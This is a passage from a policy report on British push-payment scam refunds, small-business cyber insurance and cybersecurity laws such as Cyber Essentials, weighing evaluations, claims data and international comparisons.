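Victims also have to ask for a refund to get one. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and half of scam victims had sought a refund. If the victims who never claimed lost as much on average as those who did, refunding 65% of reported losses would cover about a third of all losses. The true figure is probably higher, because people are more likely to let small losses go. Awareness may also have grown since the survey, which took place three months after the rule began.

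### What the evaluation found

Frontier Economics collected monthly data from 23 payment firms, including banks, that handle 95% of Faster Payments. It compared April to December 2023 with the rule's first year, October 2024 to September 2025, and left out the months between, when firms were already preparing. It dated each scam by the day the money moved and counted only losses that victims reported within six months, so recent scams had as long to come to light as older ones.

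Monthly losses were about 21% lower than in 2023 after adjusting for the yearly summer peak, a reduction of £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million that people sent. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of small purchase and advance-fee scams.

Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of losses by value, which was worth £39 million a year to victims. The banks' total refund bill did not change, because they were refunding a larger share of a smaller loss. However, they spent an estimated £44–56 million a year more on fraud prevention, claims handling and reporting. Frontier Economics weighs the costs and benefits like this:

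- £73 million less fraud, minus £44–56 million in costs, leaves a gain of £17–29 million a year.
- If scams that victims have not yet reported fell at the same rate, the gain is £18 million larger.
- If the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, the gain is £39 million smaller.
- With both adjustments, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

Frontier Economics still considers the net benefit likely to be positive, because online payments and AI would probably have pushed fraud up without the rule. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much fraud there would have been without it. The calculation also leaves out distress, and 85% of victims in the regulator's survey reported long-term effects.

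The largest uncertainty is whether fraud shifted to other kinds of scam. Personal losses through international transfers were stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million by 2025. Losses through crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same two years, but that growth began in 2023, before the rule, and the main estimate already includes most of it.

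The evaluation has no control group, since the rule applied to every firm at once. The best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the firms with most to lose improved most. The five firms that had received the most fraud, relative to their size, cut their rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not cut it at all. One firm outside the old voluntary code reported that its new exposure prompted a review led by the chief executive and that its losses were about half the forecast.

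Other factors also partly explain this pattern. Firms that have an unusually bad nine months tend to do better later whatever the rules, and firms with the weakest controls had the most to copy from others. Name checks also spread to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024, and the law on payment delays took effect in the same month as the refund rule. The 21% is therefore best read as the combined effect of several measures. The refund rule probably accounts for a good part of it, since firms told interviewers they had become more responsive "because we have to pay people out".

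### Why the banks report rising losses

UK Finance reported that APP losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Seers, writing for Reuters, called this the sharpest increase since the pandemic. This rise and the 21% fall can both be right, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim and includes international transfers and larger businesses in its total.

Suppose the father bought his bond in June 2024 and learned in December 2025 that it did not exist. UK Finance would probably count his loss in its 2025 or 2026 total. Frontier Economics would not count it, because he took more than six months to report it. Delays this long are common with investment scams. In 594 cases handled by a claims company, victims took an average of 18 months to report them. Investment scams account for about two-thirds of the increase in 2025. When Frontier Economics left out investment scams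 and dated its own data by the date of the claim, its totals broadly matched UK Finance's.

UK Finance (2026) objects that the evaluation's method misses the slow scams that are growing fastest. The criticism is fair, and Frontier Economics concedes that it cannot yet assess these scams.

Figures from 2026 also cast doubt on whether the fall has lasted. APP losses rose another 22% in the first half of the year, to £316 million, and cases rose 25%. Late reporting explains this rise less well, because 69% of the cases were purchase scams, and buyers soon notice when nothing arrives. Bank refunds of losses eligible under the rule also rose, from an average of £59 million a quarter over the previous three quarters to £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most since the rule began. Some of that increase comes from slow scams that began after October 2024 and are only now being reported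 to banks. Still, the 21% fall covers only the rule's first year, and losses may since have risen again.

### Do refunds make people careless?

Before the rule took effect, critics warned that customers who expected a refund would take less care, and that some would invent scams to claim the money. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is why car insurers make drivers pay the first part of a claim.

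The evidence so far suggests that making banks answer for scams has not made customers much more careless or dishonest. Banks rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and the share fell to 2% in early 2026. They rejected 0.2% of claims, worth 0.5% of the total value, because the customer had invented the scam. The regulator sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious.

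However, these rates measure banks' decisions rather than customers' behaviour. Banks told Frontier Economics that the carelessness exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm used it in over a quarter of cases, while others never used it. A few also suspected that more claims were invented than they could prove. Small purchase scams, where buyers might most easily take a risk and rely on a refund, also rose in 2025, unlike other types, but criminals moving to smaller sums could have caused that rise.

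A stronger reply to the objection, at least for now, is that three-quarters of consumers did not know about the refunds in early 2025, so the prospect of one cannot have made them careless. For the same reason, the first year is weak evidence of how consumers will behave once most of them know.

Even then, people will have reasons to be careful. Victims may lose £100, go days or weeks without their money while they pursue a claim that could fail, and often feel ashamed. The £100 is about 15% of the average loss to a purchase scam in 2025, which was about £670, but less than 1% of the father's loss. A larger deduction would make people more careful with small purchases, but it would hurt poorer victims most and do little to protect someone whom a fraudster has convinced that there is no risk.

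Before the rule began, Which? argued in its response to the *PSR consultation on Authorised push payment scams* that the proposed standard of caution set very high expectations for consumers. Banks have seldom enforced the standard, but firms differ so much that one victim can lose all the money while another who made the same mistake gets it all back.

Refunds also affect how careful companies are. A bank that owes half of each loss has a reason to improve its controls, while a platform that carries the advert loses nothing. UK Finance argues that banks therefore pay for other industries' failures, and that refunds do not stop criminals getting the money. Banks would gain from sharing the bill, but they are right that no bank can take down an advert, and that refunding the father does not recover the £12,000 from the gang. Banks recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims.

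### Australia and Singapore

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework puts duties on banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms. According to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*, a guide from the regulator for the banking sector, these companies must act to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. Parliament passed the law in February 2025, and the government designated the three sectors in May 2026. Companies had to join a single free complaints service by 1 September 2026. Most duties start on 31 March 2027, and the government expects the rest to start by the end of that year.

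The framework covers individuals and small businesses. Compensation depends mainly on whether a company failed in its duties, so the father would first complain to the companies involved and then, if necessary, to the complaints service. Proving which company failed could cost more than the victim lost, if the loss was small. The government has therefore proposed automatic refunds for victims with verified losses below A$3,000. Australians reported an average loss of about A$4,100 in 2024, but a few very large losses raise that average, so the limit could cover most victims while excluding most of the money lost.

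Australians reported losses of at least A$2.03 billion to scams in 2024. The framework is expected to cost industry A$1.021 billion over ten years, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). Its audit found that the Treasury had completed 60 of 163 planned steps by March 2026 and had 15 major delays. The Treasury also had no plan for evaluating the framework, but agreed to write one. Unless it collects data from before March 2027, it will struggle to tell whether the duties worked.

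Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect on 16 December 2024, covers only cases where a victim types login details into a fake website and the thief then moves the money. Under guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, banks must delay high-risk actions for 12 hours after someone activates a new security token on a phone. They must also send real-time alerts, let customers freeze their own accounts at any hour, and watch for accounts being emptied quickly. Phone companies must accept texts with sender names only from authorised companies and filter out known malicious links.

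If the bank failed in any of these duties, it bears the loss. If the bank met all of them and the phone company did not, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss but can still take a complaint further. This makes responsibility easier to settle than in Australia, where "reasonable steps" is open to argument. But once a bank has met every duty, it has no financial reason under the framework to do more. A British bank pays however good its controls are, so it gains from every further improvement.

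| | Britain | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have to pay | Both banks, half each | A bank, telecoms company or platform | The bank, otherwise the phone company |
| Condition | A fraudster tricked the customer into paying | The company failed in its duties (proposed: automatic below A$3,000) | A thief used phished login details and the company failed a listed duty |
| The father's £12,000 | At least £11,900 back | Depends on proving a failure | Not covered |
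| Status in December 2026 | In force since October 2024 | Most duties start on 31 March 2027 | In force since December 2024 |

Scam victims in Singapore lost at least S$1.1 billion in 2024, according to police, and in most reported cases they sent the money themselves. For these cases, Singapore has chosen to restrict payments rather than require refunds. Since July 2025, police have been able to order banks to restrict a person's account for 30 days at a time if they believe the person is about to send money to a fraudster and will not listen to warnings.

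### What Britain may change next

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) scheduled a formal consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027, with changes to follow within six months. It intends to cover claims that banks cannot settle within 35 business days, and to clarify when banks may reject a claim because the customer was careless. It is also considering the 13-month limit for reporting a scam. That limit matters for investment scams because the average victim in the claims company's cases took 18 months to report one.

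The payments regulator also plans to collect data every year on the platforms and phone services that fraudsters use, and to publish figures for 2024 and 2025. Publicity alone may not achieve much. After the regulator published comparable figures on banks, Frontier Economics found that few customers switched and that firms used the numbers mainly to compare themselves with rivals. The regulator has no power to make a platform refund anyone, so the banks want new laws and tougher duties from Ofcom, the communications regulator. The planned scope contains no proposal to extend refunds to firms with 10 or more staff or to councils.

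## Cyber insurance requirements

Britain's refund rule doesn't cover a firm with 20 staff, so if its bookkeeper pays a false invoice, the bank may refund nothing. Insurance is the firm's other way of getting money back. Policymakers have also hoped that insurers would raise security standards, because insurers can refuse customers without MFA and have to pay when customers are robbed. Woods and Moore found little evidence to support that hope in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* More data has appeared since, most of it from companies that sell insurance.

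### From the application to the claim

A small firm applying for cyber insurance first fills in a form about its turnover, customer data and security controls. *Does Cyber Insurance promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (Adriko and Nurse, 2024) compared 68 such forms from Britain, the United States and Australia with three security standards. The forms covered a reasonable share of the standards but had little on incident response and recovery. Insurers can follow up with interviews, visits or audits, but a small firm's premium rarely justifies the expense, so they often decide from the form alone.

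An owner applying for cyber insurance may be asked whether she requires MFA for all remote access and not know whether reading company email on a phone counts. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) warns that some applicants give incomplete or misleading answers because they are unsure or because an honest answer could count against them.

Many insurers also scan the firm's systems from the internet, much as an attacker would, looking for open remote-access services and outdated firewalls. Those are sensible targets. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a study for the insurers' own research association, reports that 45% of ransomware claims at the insurer Coalition in 2024 began with access through a virtual private network (VPN), which connects staff to the office from elsewhere, and 18% through remote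 desktop software. But the scan cannot show whether the backups work or whether the bookkeeper's mailbox requires MFA. Hijacked business email and diverted payments made up 58% of all claims in Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), so an outside scan is weakest against the most common losses.

The insurer decides whether to offer cover and on what conditions, typically multi-factor authentication (MFA) and backups. Guy Carpenter, part of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, traces these demands to the surge in ransomware from 2019, after which firms lacking any of 12 controls risked being refused cover. The price depends on factors such as the customer's turnover, its industry and the most the insurer will pay. The policy also sets an excess, which is the first part of a loss and is paid by the customer.

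During the year, the insurer may repeat the scan and send warnings. Its emails have an advantage over those from unknown researchers because the owner knows the sender. Some insurers also help customers fix the problem, though in one survey cited by Pain and Romanosky, 32.5% of respondents did not know that their policy included such free services.

After an attack, the owner calls a helpline, and the insurer pays for investigators and lawyers, usually chosen from an approved list. In American, Canadian and British data, payouts covered close to 70% of what an incident cost small and medium businesses. A firm with no security staff may value the specialists as much as the money. One manager told DSIT's interviewers that he had taken out cover mainly because he was on his own and wanted professional advice.

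### How a condition changes the owner's decision

The earlier calculation for the tile company, applied to the kitchen company with illustrative figures, shows why conditions matter. The kitchen company has a 2% yearly chance of losing £20,000, and MFA would halve that chance. Setting it up takes four hours at £20 an hour, or £80. If 20 people each spend ten seconds a day on it for 230 days, that takes 12.8 hours, or £256, so the first year costs £336. The insurance excess is £2,500.

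| Owner's situation | Yearly gain from MFA | Worth £336? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0.02 × £20,000 × 0.5 = £200 | No |
| Insurance with no security condition | 0.02 × £2,500 × 0.5 = £25 | No |
| Insurance £350 cheaper with MFA | £25 + £350 = £375 | Yes |
| No insurance without MFA, and a client who hires only insured firms, worth £1,000 a year after the premium | £25 + £1,000 = £1,025 | Yes |

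MFA is less attractive to a firm whose insurance doesn't require it than to a firm with no insurance, because the insurer bears most of the loss. Critics feared the same moral hazard from bank refunds. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, a theoretical analysis, similarly finds that in most cases insurance reduces firms' efforts to prevent a breach but increases their efforts to limit the damage afterwards.

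The last row is realistic, since some firms buy cover only because a customer's contract requires it. The discount in the third row may be less realistic. A study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, summarised by Pain and Romanosky, examined contracts sold through one of the largest American brokers between 2019 and 2022. It found that small firms' scores from outside security scans had no meaningful effect on their premiums. Insurers controlled their exposure mainly by limiting how much they would pay, which gives an owner little reason to improve security.

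### Who is insured, and on what terms

In DSIT's survey, 47% of British businesses and 35% of charities said they had some insurance against cyber risks. Among small businesses, the figure was 55%. Most of those insured have it as part of a wider business policy. A 2025 survey by the market research company GlobalData, reported by Life Insurance International, found lower figures for smaller firms.

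| Size of firm | Part of a wider policy (DSIT) | Separate cyber policy (DSIT) | Any cyber insurance (GlobalData) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 37% | 8% | 26.4% |
| Small | 40% | 15% | 40.1% |
| Medium | 36% | 24% | 63% |

GlobalData also found that only 13.1% of sole traders had cover. The survey results probably differ because many owners are unsure what their business policy includes. In DSIT's survey, 22% of businesses did not know whether they had any cyber insurance, even though the respondent was the person most responsible for security.

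DSIT does not report whether cover inside a wider policy comes with security conditions, and there seems to be no published count. Indirect evidence suggests such conditions rarely change what firms do. First, 47% of businesses were insured and 47% had MFA. If every insured firm had MFA, no uninsured firm could have it, which is very unlikely, so many insured firms must lack it. Second, an owner who doesn't know she is insured cannot be following the policy's conditions. Third, *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) found off-the-shelf policies in California whose price did not vary with revenue, industry or security.

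Cyber cover within a wider policy can still fall short of what the owner expects. The policy may contain a general duty to take reasonable care, which the owner may not read closely until after a loss. Insurance Business' *Nearly three-quarters of UK SMEs hit by cyber incidents* reports a British survey by Coalition in which 35% of firms that had once bought a separate cyber policy no longer had one, and the same proportion believed their wider policy was enough. Coalition sells separate policies, so it benefits when owners doubt their wider ones, but owners would still be wise to check what theirs covers.

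The split between separate and wider policies limits how much insurers can achieve. Suppose a third of insured small firms would turn on MFA only because an insurer insisted. Requiring it only in separate policies would lead 5% of small firms to turn on MFA (0.15 × 0.33). Including the requirement in wider policies too would raise that to about 18% (0.55 × 0.33).

### Which controls go with fewer claims

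The most detailed published figures come from Marsh McLennan, which compared clients' questionnaires with claims for American incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the chance of an incident among firms without the control by the chance among firms with it. A ratio of 2 means that firms without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

| Control | Ratio | Share of firms that had it |
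|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on all systems | 5.58 | 96% |
| Tools that restrict administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Yearly simulated phishing emails | 1.76 | 89% |
| Fixing critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |
| MFA for remote access, administrators and sensitive data | 1.44 | Not given |
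| MFA for administrators, considered by itself | 0.85 | Not given |

A ratio of 1.44 means about 31% fewer incidents among firms with all three kinds of MFA. But the analysts considered each control separately, so the ratios also reflect how well run the firms are. The last row links MFA for administrators to more incidents, which the control is unlikely to have caused. Fixing critical flaws quickly also appears to help less than fixing the less dangerous "high" ones, probably because the few firms that fix both quickly are unusually careful. The first ratio depends on the 4% of firms without the control, which may have neglected much else.

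Firms that sent test phishing emails had far fewer incidents, but in the San Diego trial, which is better evidence, such exercises barely lowered the click rate. Most of the 1.76 in the phishing row therefore probably reflects the kind of firm that runs these exercises rather than the effect of the exercises.

In Marsh McLennan's newer study, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), software that watches each computer for intruders ranked first, followed by monitoring of system logs, staff training and planning for incidents. Firms that rehearsed their response were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Rehearsing cannot keep an intruder out, so the link again suggests that firms that rehearse are more careful in general, though a quick response may stop a small incident from becoming serious. Firms with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to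 have a breach than firms with other MFA.

These clients are quite different from the kitchen company. Between 90% and 100% of them had MFA, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk*. Marsh McLennan also earns money from selling insurance and security advice, although a ranking that changes between studies is unlikely to have been invented for marketing.

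Coalition's claims are closer to a small firm's experience. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that 1.54% of Coalition's more than 100,000 policies had a claim in 2025, up 3% from the year before, while the average claim fell 19% to $116,000. Claims therefore cost about 17% less per policy (1.03 × 0.81 = 0.83). Coalition credits better security and faster responses, but it has no comparison with uninsured firms, and the average also falls when customers report more small incidents.

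The average claim that small and medium businesses made to the insurer Chubb fell from about $215,000 in 2024 to $142,000 in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026). But Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026), which covers Europe and Britain, describes sharp rises in both the number and size of these businesses' claims.

### Whether insurers cause the improvement

Companies often say that insurance made them improve. In a Sophos survey, 76% of organisations with a policy had invested in security in order to apply, and in a Delinea survey, 96% had bought at least one security product before getting approval. Pain and Romanosky cite both surveys, but Sophos and Delinea sell security products. Assured (2025), a cyber insurance specialist, disputed Delinea's later claim that prices and demands were rising, and said it was "staggered" by how little the report matched its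 experience. Respondents also cannot know what they would have done without an insurer.

British figures suggest that insurers' requirements matter less than other causes in the adoption of multi-factor authentication (MFA). The share of businesses with MFA rose from 40% to 47% in a year, while the share with insurance rose only from 45% to 47%. Among large businesses, 90% have MFA but only 54% report cyber insurance. Many companies evidently adopt MFA without an insurer requiring it, and those persuaded by an insurer may have been close to adopting it anyway.

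*Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, a 2021 paper by MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan for the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, concluded that insurance did less for security practice than policymakers and businesses might hope. Adriko and Nurse describe interviews in Sweden that gave a more favourable picture, in which insurers imposed requirements on their customers.

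Ning's study comes closest to testing what happens after a firm buys cover. It found no evidence that insured firms became more likely to have an incident or that their security scores got worse. This is reassuring about moral hazard, but it does not show that insurance improves security. Riskier firms were also more likely to buy cover, so comparing insured with uninsured firms would make insurance look worse than it is.

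Some of the leading researchers have ties to the insurance industry. Daniel Woods is a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh and principal security researcher at the insurer Coalition, according to Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*. He and Sezaneh Seymour, who also works for Coalition, wrote the review that ranked closing off exposed systems above MFA. Their access to claims makes the research possible, but it would be useful for an independent team to check the findings against the same data.

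### The Travelers case

International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois with about 150 employees, obtained a $1 million policy from the insurer Travelers in April 2022. Its chief executive had signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication (MFA) for administrator access. The company suffered a ransomware attack in May. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers told the court its investigators had found MFA on the firewall but not on the server or anywhere else.

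Travelers asked the court in July to cancel the policy from the start. In August both sides agreed to cancel it, leaving the company with no cover for any claim, according to Insurance Journal (2022). No judge ruled on whether the statement was false or deliberate. When the company applied, it had told Travelers about a ransomware attack in December 2020 in which the intruders used an administrator's password, but Travelers still did not discover the missing MFA before it sold the policy.

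Owners have a weak incentive to be truthful when insurers check their answers only after a claim. In the kitchen company's case, an honest owner expects to pay £336 for MFA and £25 towards losses, or £361 in the first year. An owner who ticks the box without turning MFA on expects to pay £50 in excess, plus £350 in refused claims if the insurer always finds out. Honesty is cheaper only if the insurer would catch at least 89% of false answers (50 + 350 × 0.89 ≈ 361). Investigations cost money, so an insurer may not investigate every small claim thoroughly enough to do that.

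An owner may wrongly tell an insurer that the firm's email uses multi-factor authentication (MFA) because the bank login does, and the firm can lose its cover even if the mistake was honest. An insurer could avoid this by asking the customer's permission to confirm the email setting with the mail provider before the policy starts. Pain and Romanosky recommend that insurers get such data through partnerships with technology companies, but note that customers worry it will be used to raise their premiums. A promise to use the data only to confirm that customers meet the policy's conditions would help.

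### Falling prices, exclusions and the firms left out

Insurers demand the most security from customers after heavy losses. Premiums rose by 50% to 100% in 2021 and 2022, while in Europe they fell by 12% in 2025, according to figures quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. When prices fall, an insurer that insists on MFA can lose the customer to a rival that doesn't. Some researchers call this a race to the bottom. It is disputed whether insurers loosened their conditions in 2025, since Infosecurity Magazine reports that buyers had to provide more evidence of their security and faced more exclusions.

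The firms that strict conditions exclude are often those least able to survive an attack. More firms go without cover because they lack interest and never apply, so insurers' conditions cannot influence them. When DSIT asked uninsured British businesses for their reasons, 39% had not heard of cyber insurance, 34% said it was not a budget priority and 19% found it too expensive.

Policies typically exclude war, state-sponsored attacks and failures of power or telecoms networks. Some cover a supplier's breakdown only if the policy names that supplier, and fewer cover breakdowns caused by a fault than those caused by an attack. The limit for diverted payments may be lower than for other losses, and some insurers pay only if staff had checked the payment by phone.

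Few claims seem to fail on these grounds. The broker Willis Towers Watson found that 92% of 4,650 notified losses were covered. However, the figure excludes firms that insurers had turned away, and a covered loss can still exceed the policy limit.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

A cyber policy usually covers an event, such as a break-in or a ransomware attack, whatever tool the attacker used. If an AI agent encrypted an organisation's files, the organisation would therefore claim in the usual way. Cover for deepfake fraud was less clear, because policies on payment fraud often specify how the false instruction must arrive. In 2024 the insurer Coalition added wording to policies in the United States and Canada to confirm that they cover instructions given through a deepfake.

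Much of the other new policy wording concerns customers' own use of AI. Some policies now cover tampering with a firm's training data, or claims that its AI system infringed copyright. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses insurance for AI agents. Neither kind of cover helps a kitchen company that doesn't build AI systems and wants protection from criminals who use them.

The exclusion for state-sponsored attacks could matter more. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out much of a hacking campaign against several targets. If criminals and governments use similar tools, victims and insurers may find it harder to tell who was responsible. The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, which favours the customer, but a dispute could delay payment when the customer most needs it.

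Insurers also fear many claims at once. An automated tool that exploits one flaw on thousands of machines could hit a large share of an insurer's customers within hours. Insurers already limit payouts and exclude some failures that affect many customers at once, and could tighten both. Coalition's 2026 report and the Chubb figures cover claims up to the end of 2025, before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September 2026. If that rise causes heavy losses, the experience of 2021 and 2022 suggests that insurers will raise prices at renewal and again require more controls.

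## Laws, certification and purchasing rules

Unlike an insurer, a legislature can require MFA even from firms that don't want insurance, but most cyber security laws leave out organisations as small as the tile company. Governments have tried four approaches: ordering organisations to protect themselves, rewarding those that do, buying only from those with a certificate, and placing duties on technology suppliers. The table shows what each would mean for a six-person tile company where it applies.

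| Approach | Example | Effect on the tile company | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on the organisation | Safeguards Rule (US) | None, since it covers financial businesses | MFA compulsory since June 2023 |
| | Financial-services rule (New York) | None, for the same reason | Last MFA duties began in November 2025 |
| | NIS2 directive (EU) | None, because the firm is too small | National laws were due by October 2024 |
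| Reward for compliance | Data Protection Act (Ohio) | A defence against some lawsuits | In force since November 2018 |
| | Senate Bill 2610 (Texas) | Protection from punitive damages | In force since September 2025 |
| Purchasing and certification | Cyber Essentials (UK) | Voluntary unless a buyer asks for it | Running since 2014 |
| Duty on suppliers | Ban on shared default passwords (UK) | Safer new routers and cameras | In force since April 2024 |
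| | Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Longer and more automatic updates | Reporting since September 2026, most duties from December 2027 |
| | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Depends on the size of its IT provider | Still before Parliament |

### Duties on the organisation itself

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Safeguards Rule covers non-bank businesses that handle people's finances, such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. They must have a written security programme, put a qualified person in charge of it, encrypt customer information and require MFA for anyone who uses their systems. The qualified person can work for an outside provider and can approve in writing an equally strong alternative to MFA.

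A business with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers, such as a two-person tax office with 900 clients, does not need a written risk assessment, a written incident plan, yearly penetration tests (commissioned attempts to break in) or a yearly report to its directors. This exemption removes most of the paperwork, but the business still needs MFA, the measure that does most to protect a mailbox.

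New York's Department of Financial Services makes a similar distinction for the insurers, agents and lenders it licenses. Since November 2025 they have had to use MFA for anyone accessing any of their systems. A company qualifies for lighter rules if it has fewer than 20 staff, or earned under $7.5 million in each of the last three years, or has assets under $15 million. An insurance agency with six staff doesn't need a security chief or penetration tests, but it must use MFA for remote access, administrator accounts, and outside services that hold clients' private information, such as most agencies' cloud email.

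Every April, New York also asks each company to certify that it complied during the previous year, or to admit that it did not and say when it will. An owner who has fallen behind can therefore say so without giving up her licence.

The cost of these duties is disputed. While lobbying against the FTC's rule change, the American car dealers' trade association estimated that an average dealership would pay almost $300,000 to comply and more than $275,000 a year afterwards. Much of that was for staff and testing that a small dealer could buy from a provider or avoid through the exemption. MFA alone costs far less, judging by the tile company's £117.

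Regulators mostly enforce security rules after a breach. In August 2025 New York's regulator fined Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator, $2 million after a phishing attack on an employee's mailbox that lacked MFA. The case gives other companies a reason to comply, but no regulator could investigate every small firm this way.

DSIT's survey figures imply that Britain has about 1.42 million businesses with employees. If the law required every business to use MFA and a regulator inspected 1,000 a year, the average firm could expect a visit about once in 1,400 years. The owner in the first calculation would lose £77 by adopting MFA (£117 in costs less £40 in expected savings), so a fine would have to be about £110,000 to change her mind by itself. Many owners obey laws without calculating, so the real effect would be larger than this suggests. But they would first have to hear of the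 law, and many have not heard of the existing official guidance.

The European Union avoided the problem by exempting most small firms. Its NIS2 directive, passed in 2022, sets security duties for organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health, food and digital services. It generally covers those with at least 50 staff, or with both turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. It also covers a few kinds of organisation at any size, such as companies that run parts of the internet's address system. According to Mellafe, the directive applies to about 160,000 organisations. That is well under 1% of Europe's businesses. Member states had until October 2024 to put it into national law, and many were late. In May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of them.

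The directive still affects small firms indirectly, because the organisations it covers must manage risks from their direct suppliers. A tile company that works for a hospital may receive a questionnaire about its security. A single question about MFA on email could do some good, but if the hospital sends eighty questions written for a software company, the owner will probably tick whatever answers will keep the contract.

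### Rewards for compliance

Ohio and Texas offer firms protection in court instead of threatening them with fines. Under Ohio's law, a business sued over a data breach can defend itself by proving that its written security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised standard. The law lists several, including the American government's Cybersecurity Framework and the CIS Controls, a ranked list of measures from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. What counts as reasonable depends on the firm's size and resources. The defence works only against tort claims (claims that the firm's carelessness caused harm), not claims for breach of contract.

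The Texas law covers businesses with fewer than 250 staff and sets three levels. Firms with 100 or more staff must follow a full standard, while firms with 20 to 99 need only the 56 measures in the most basic group of the CIS Controls. Firms with fewer than 20 have "simplified requirements", with password policies and staff training given as examples. Both are among the measures with the least evidence behind them. The law does not mention MFA for these firms.

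A firm that qualifies in Texas is protected only from exemplary damages, the extra sum a court may add as punishment. It may still have to compensate the people it harmed. Texas courts award exemplary damages only for fraud, malice or gross negligence, and few small firms that suffer a breach are guilty of any of these.

The promise is therefore worth little to a small firm. Suppose an Ohio firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a breach lawsuit that would cost it $100,000. A defence that always succeeded would save it an average of $100 a year. Writing and maintaining the programme might take five days a year, which is $1,000 at $25 an hour. For a clinic with 50,000 patient records, the programme could be worth the cost, because a lawsuit is more likely and more expensive. Neither law would do much about the tile company's main risk, which is a customer paying a thief, because that dispute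 would mostly be about whether the customer still owes the money under the contract.

These laws need no inspectors, but the firm has to prove what it did, perhaps years later, and the breach itself will look like evidence against it. No published study seems to have measured whether either law changed what small firms do.

### Cyber Essentials: the controls and who needs the certificate

Britain's Cyber Essentials is a certificate that any organisation can apply for. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* describes it as the minimum standard that the government recommends for organisations of all sizes. It has five controls:

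- **Firewalls** let in from the internet only the connections the organisation needs.
- **Secure configuration** means changing factory settings and removing programs and accounts that nobody uses.
- **User access control** gives each person their own account with only the access their job requires. MFA belongs here.
- **Malware protection** stops harmful programs from running.
- **Security update management** means installing fixes promptly, within 14 days for serious flaws.

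Backups and payment checks are not on the list. A certified firm can still lose its files to ransomware or pay a false invoice.

For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation answers an online questionnaire, a director signs it and an assessor reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus has the same requirements, but the assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's computers. Both certificates last a year. *Avoiding the auto-fail under cyber essentials’ new rules* (Kehoe, 2026) describes stricter rules in 2026 that make some failings an automatic fail. One is leaving MFA off a cloud service that offers it, which is the most important gap for the bookkeeper's mailbox.

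Since 2014, the UK government has required bidders for some public contracts to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate or show equivalent controls, according to its *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025). These contracts mainly involve personal information or certain IT products and services. *PPN 014 (PA 2023)* lists who must apply the rule: central departments, their agencies and NHS bodies. Councils may apply it but do not have to. A firm that tiles a school kitchen for a council will probably never be subject to the rule.

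### How many firms hold it

In DSIT's survey, the share of businesses with a certificate rose from 3% to 5% in a year. Among small businesses it rose from 5% to 12%, and among large ones from 21% to 35%. Only 17% of businesses had heard of the scheme when an interviewer named it.

The scheme's own records suggest lower take-up among small firms. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) compares the 46,245 basic certificates issued between July 2025 and June 2026 with the number of British employers, and puts take-up at 7.4% of small firms and 1.4% of micro firms. Charities and public bodies hold some of those certificates, so the true shares are lower. Some survey respondents may have confused having the controls with having the certificate. CyberSmart sells certification, but it has no obvious reason to understate take-up.

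Government announcements use a larger total, 61,430, which counts Plus holders twice because it adds the 15,185 Plus certificates to the basic ones that every Plus holder also has. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of the basic certificates were renewals, which leaves roughly 12,000 new ones. At that rate, it would take more than fifty years to reach half of Britain's employers, even if nobody ever let a certificate lapse.

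Buyers have driven much of the take-up of Cyber Essentials. In a survey for Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), 35% of organisations that had held a certificate said they first got it mainly because government contracts required it. Muncaster reports that, according to the government, none of the past year's applicants applied because a customer asked. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the newer one excludes public contracts or comes from a differently worded question.

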